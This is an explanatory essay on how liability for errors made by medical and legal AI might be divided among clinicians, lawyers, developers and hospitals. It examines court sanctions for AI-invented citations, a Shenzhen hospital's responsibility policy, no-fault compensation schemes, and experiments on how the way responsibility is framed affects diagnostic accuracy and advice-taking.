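The main objection is that the rule demands more than a doctor can do. Christopher Myers, Shefali Patil and a colleague argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that hospitals expect doctors both to use AI to reduce errors and to know when it is wrong. A doctor can fail by trusting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and often can't tell which is the danger with a particular patient. The result is "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians", as quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Patil said this makes doctors hesitate and threatens patient care, according to Healthcare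 in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* Some British doctors also worry about answering for errors in AI output, as Nazem (2026) reports in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*.

Myers and colleagues offered an argument, not new data. Negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection, but courts see only cases in which the doctor's trust or distrust of the AI turned out to be wrong, so a doctor may reasonably feel that only perfection is safe. Myers and colleagues want hospitals to provide checklists, track which uses of AI work, share the results with doctors and let them practice on simulated patients. The FSMB also asks hospitals for training and performance reports. But if a hospital provides neither, it faces no penalty under a rule that makes the doctor answer for everything.

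A different objection applies where AI is better than doctors. Medical Economics describes an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* arguing that when AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, it also outperforms doctors working with AI. If that is right, giving a doctor the last word so that someone can answer for the decision would cause some misdiagnoses.

### Lawyers who filed invented citations

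Courts have applied the rule strictly to lawyers whose AI tools invented legal cases. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disciplined two immigration lawyers over briefs that cited nonexistent cases, attributed false quotations to real ones and badly misrepresented others. Unlicensed law graduates had drafted the briefs. The firm banned AI and told its writers to check their citations, but no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

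The Ninth Circuit held that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, and that it generally doesn't matter whether a machine or a person made up the citation. It did not punish the lawyers in the case for using AI. ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that each had to pay $2,500 and lost the right to practice before the court for six months, mainly because they had blamed typing errors and repeatedly denied that AI was involved. Their clients had already won the appeal, so the court was judging the lawyers' conduct and not its result.

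The rule suits lawyers better than radiologists. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in minutes whether a case exists, but a radiologist can't look up whether a patient is bleeding. The Ninth Circuit also warns about AI citing real cases that don't support the claim. The court suggests these errors may prove more dangerous in the long run because finding them often takes close reading. They are more like a misread scan, although a lawyer can still check the citation by reading the case.

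Lawyers can be held responsible for errors in court filings they didn't sign. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge fined a California lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed invented citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. Courts seem to adjust the penalty to how much control a lawyer had and how honestly the lawyer responded.

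It is hard to tell how well the sanctions work. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects rulings that discuss invented AI content in *AI Hallucination Cases*. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted the American entries involving lawyers:

| Year | US entries involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to mid-October | 361 |

Lawyers have kept missing AI errors that take minutes to check, even though a $5,000 penalty in a 2023 case, *Mata v. Avianca*, made the danger well known. This doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because lawyers' use of AI has also grown, nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs were accurate, and courts may have become better at spotting the errors. But hospitals shouldn't expect the threat of punishment to make doctors catch errors that are much harder to see.

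### Whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply

Under a second approach, whoever could have prevented the harm at the least expense pays for it, regardless of who made the decision. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The best argument for it is that a party who has to pay for a harm will usually prevent it if prevention is cheap.

The invented hospital from earlier sections, for example, scans 10,000 patients, and its radiologists override 541 flags, 90 of them wrongly. Suppose every extra look at a scan costs $50. The hospital could have a second radiologist check each override, or the developer could choose a more sensitive setting that raises 975 more flags.

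| Precaution | Extra looks | Extra bleeds found | Cost per bleed found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital has a colleague check every override | 541 | 45 | About $600 |
| Developer chooses a more sensitive setting | 975 | At most 5 | At least $9,750 |

When a radiologist overrides an AI flag and misses a bleed that a second look would have found, the hospital should pay, because it can hire a colleague to be on duty and the radiologist can't. If the developer had released a faulty update, responsibility would shift toward the developer, because a single test before release could have covered every hospital.

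The same reasoning supports a proposal by a researcher quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that AI systems should display their uncertainty, so that clinicians don't have to keep second-guessing a tool that sounds certain. One change by the developer would spare thousands of doctors that work. The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* takes a step in this direction by holding doctors responsible for their decisions, and whoever created, tested or updated the technology responsible for that work.

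The main objection is that a court would have to estimate the cost of precautions nobody took, after seeing the harm and with much of the evidence held by the developer. Preventing many harms also takes care from more than one party. If the hospital paid for every missed bleed, its radiologists would have less reason to look closely, and if the radiologists paid, the developer would have less reason to test. The rule can't determine who is to blame, because it concerns cost.

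### One hospital's written policy

Responsibility can also depend on what went wrong. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a policy at a hospital in Shenzhen, where a language model suggests diagnoses within traditional Chinese medicine. Software first compares each suggestion with the patient's symptoms and test results. A physician with at least three years' experience in the specialty then accepts it, changes it and records why, or rejects it. The system logs every override.

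| What went wrong | Who answers |
|---|---|
| A proven design flaw, insufficient training data, or a known error that the developer left uncorrected after notice | The developers, meaning the hospital's own AI center and an outside company |
| The clinician skipped the required verification | The clinician |
| The clinician overrode a correct recommendation | The clinician |
| Poor deployment, staff training or record-keeping | The hospital |
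| The AI and the clinician were both wrong by the standard of care | Hospital managers, the developer and independent experts decide case by case |

The strength of this policy is that the parties know their duties in advance, and each answers mainly for what it controls. The logs would also settle some disputes that would otherwise depend on a doctor's memory.

The policy's main weakness is that it depends on someone finding out what went wrong. If nobody can prove a flaw in an opaque model, the developer may no longer share responsibility, while the clinician still has what the policy calls "ultimate responsibility" for the decision. The policy also doesn't clearly assign responsibility when the AI is wrong without a provable flaw and a physician properly checks its advice and reasonably accepts it. The joint review covers only cases in which both fell below the standard of care, so the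 physician seems to be responsible by default.

The clause on overrides is harsher than negligence law because it makes clinicians liable for harm whenever they override a recommendation that turns out to be correct, even if they were careful. At the invented hospital, that would cover all 90 wrong overrides, including those that were reasonable at the time. People may also dispute whether a recommendation was correct because, as Peng and colleagues note, traditional Chinese diagnosis relies on experience and is hard to standardize.

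The hospital also has a conflict of interest. It wrote the policy, its AI center counts as one of the developers, and its ethics committee helps run the review after an incident. Peng and colleagues report that nurses have walked less and patients have been more satisfied since the system was introduced, but those results don't show whether the policy divides responsibility fairly.

### Compensation without fault

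All of these rules work poorly when everyone was careful and the patient was harmed anyway. A compensation fund or an insurance policy could pay that patient without anyone having to prove a mistake. Developers and hospitals could pay into a fund in proportion to how many patients their systems advise on. CPME (2024), the committee that represents national medical associations in Europe, has taken a small step in this direction by encouraging insurance cover for AI.

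New Zealand separates compensation from accountability. Since 1974 it has run a public scheme that pays for accidental injuries, including many from medical treatment, without proof of fault. In return, injured people generally can't sue for compensation. The medical regulator still holds doctors responsible for every decision they make with AI, but this mostly puts their professional standing at risk rather than their money.

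The main objection to a compensation fund is that people who don't pay for their mistakes may take less care. How much this matters depends on how the fund sets its charges. Suppose five patients are injured in every 10,000 scans, and the fund pays each of them $400,000 and covers the cost with a flat charge of $200 a scan. A hospital that cuts its injuries from five to two per 10,000 scans still pays $200 a scan. If the fund bases each hospital's charge on its own injury record, that hospital's charge falls to $80 a scan, so it has a reason to improve.

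A fund must still decide whether the AI's advice caused the injury, which is hard when the patient already had a bleed on arrival. The hospital would still owe the family an explanation.

### How a rule changes the safest choice

Liability could push a doctor toward an AI's advice. For illustration, suppose a harmed patient wins 50% of the time if the doctor followed the AI and 73% of the time if the doctor overrode it, using rates borrowed from the mock-juror experiment on a missed brain bleed. Suppose also that mistakes in either direction harm the patient equally.

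Let p be the probability, in the doctor's judgment, that the AI is wrong. Following the AI harms the patient only if the AI is wrong, so the chance of liability is 0.50 × p. Overriding harms the patient only if the AI is right, so the chance is 0.73 × (1 − p). Overriding is legally safer when

0.73 × (1 − p) < 0.50 × p

which means that p must be greater than 0.73/1.23, or about 59%. For the patient, overriding is better as soon as p passes 50%.

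When a doctor is between 50% and 59% sure that the AI is wrong, the doctor's legal interest conflicts with the patient's interest. For 100 patients where the doctor is 55% sure, overriding the AI would harm 45 and lead to about 33 successful claims, while following it would harm 55 and lead to about 28. A doctor who cares only about liability would therefore follow the AI and harm ten more people.

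The same calculation works for the other rules. In the row for the Shenzhen policy, the joint review leaves the clinician with a third of the liability for following wrong advice, a figure invented for the example.

| Rule | Doctor's liability after following wrong advice | Doctor's liability after overriding right advice | Override only if more sure than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock jurors' verdicts | 50% | 73% | 59% |
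| Doctor pays for every harm | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Shenzhen policy | 33% | 100% | 75% |
| Compensation without fault | 0% | 0% | No legal threshold |

Making the doctor pay for every harm gives the best incentive, because wrongly following the AI costs the doctor as much as wrongly overriding it. But even a doctor who chose perfectly would pay for 45 of the 100 patients, which is unfair. A hospital that paid for every harm would also want its doctors to override the AI once the chance that it's wrong passes 50%, and could spread the cost over all its patients. No-fault compensation gives doctors no financial reason to prefer either choice, so it relies on their wish to help their patients.

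The 59% is not an estimate of what doctors do, since few of them know these odds. The two mistakes are also rarely equal. Patients seldom sue after a doctor follows a false alarm, and if only 10% of those harmed that way won compensation, the threshold would rise to 88%. In a stroke, wrongly overriding a flag may do much more damage than wrongly following one, so the doctor ought to be well over 50% sure the flag is wrong before overriding it, regardless of liability.

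### Telling doctors who is responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether the rule for dividing responsibility affects how well doctors diagnose. They randomly assigned licensed Chinese physicians to four groups and analyzed results from 96 (24 per group) after excluding nine who failed attention checks. Each physician worked online through ten written cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam, half easy and half difficult. For each case, they gave a diagnosis, rated their confidence, and then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, they could change their own.

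Three of the groups read a statement about how doctors and the AI's developers share responsibility, and later saw reminders of it. One group read that the doctor was fully responsible, and another that the doctor and the developers were equally responsible. In the third, which Liu and Wu call the dynamic group, the reminders were tied to disagreements between the doctor and the AI. The control group read no such statement.

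| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Calibration error is the gap between a physician's accuracy and their confidence, rescaled to 0–1, so lower is better. The groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly before they saw the AI's advice.

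The dynamic group had significantly better accuracy and calibration than the control group. It got about one more case right out of ten, with a plausible range from less than half a case to two. The equal group's lower accuracy wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.07), but its calibration was significantly worse. Full responsibility made no significant difference to either measure. Liu and Wu conclude that the pressure of liability may not be enough to overcome doctors' biases. That goes too far, because the physicians only read a statement on a screen and faced no real liability. With 24 people per group, the data are also consistent with full responsibility having raised or lowered accuracy by nearly ten points.

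Liu and Wu suggest that the equal group did worse because sharing responsibility made people less vigilant, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. They didn't measure how responsible anyone felt, so this is a guess. The equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their answers about equally often, so the dynamic group must have chosen better when to change. That might be because a prompt at the moment of disagreement made people reread the case, whatever it said about responsibility. To test this, another group would need a prompt at the same moment that said only "check again".

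The dynamic group's calibration was surprisingly good, with an average gap of four points. With only ten cases, each answer moves a physician's accuracy by ten points, so even a physician who knew their own ability exactly would often be off by about ten points through luck. A larger study needs to confirm the result before a hospital relies on it. The physicians were also judging written cases without a patient waiting, and Liu and Wu warn that doctors may start to ignore such prompts when they see them every day.

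### Choosing an advisor who can share the blame

Rules about responsibility may also influence whose advice people seek. Gazit, Arazy and Hertz (2023), in *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, asked 806 people to choose between a human and an algorithm as their advisor on a medical or financial decision. Participants also rated how responsible each advisor would be. They saw the human as more responsible than the algorithm, and how responsible they thought the advisors were affected whether they chose the human. Some participants faced a condition that made it harder to pass responsibility on to the advisor. This changed how responsible they considered the human, but not the algorithm, as if they had never expected the algorithm to carry any of the burden. (The journal published an erratum to the article in 2025.)

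So some people may reject a better AI because they can't share the blame with it. A rule that made developers visibly answerable for the AI's advice might reduce that reluctance. But the participants only imagined these decisions, and rating the advisors' responsibility before choosing may have made them think about it more than they otherwise would have.

Sharing blame can also make people accept bad advice. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, gave 143 managers a deliberately poor sales forecast and let them correct it. The managers earned more if the final forecast was accurate. If it was badly wrong, they normally had to write a justification, but some were told they wouldn't have to if they left the advisor's forecast unchanged.

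| Advisor | Average correction when managers had to justify errors | Average correction when they could blame the advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| AI | 5.2% | 6.0% |

Managers who could blame a human expert corrected the poor forecast about half as much as those who could not. Their final forecasts were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.4% instead of 17.0%, a borderline significant difference. Being able to blame the AI had no such effect, probably because managers doubted that a superior would accept that excuse.

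That may not last if doctors come to see a fluent chatbot as something like a colleague, because a rule that excuses them for following it could then lead them to accept advice they would otherwise have corrected. Among managers who could blame the AI, those who felt comfortable interacting with such systems corrected its forecast by 4.5%, and the others by 6.9%, though the comparison is weak because only 33 managers were in that condition.
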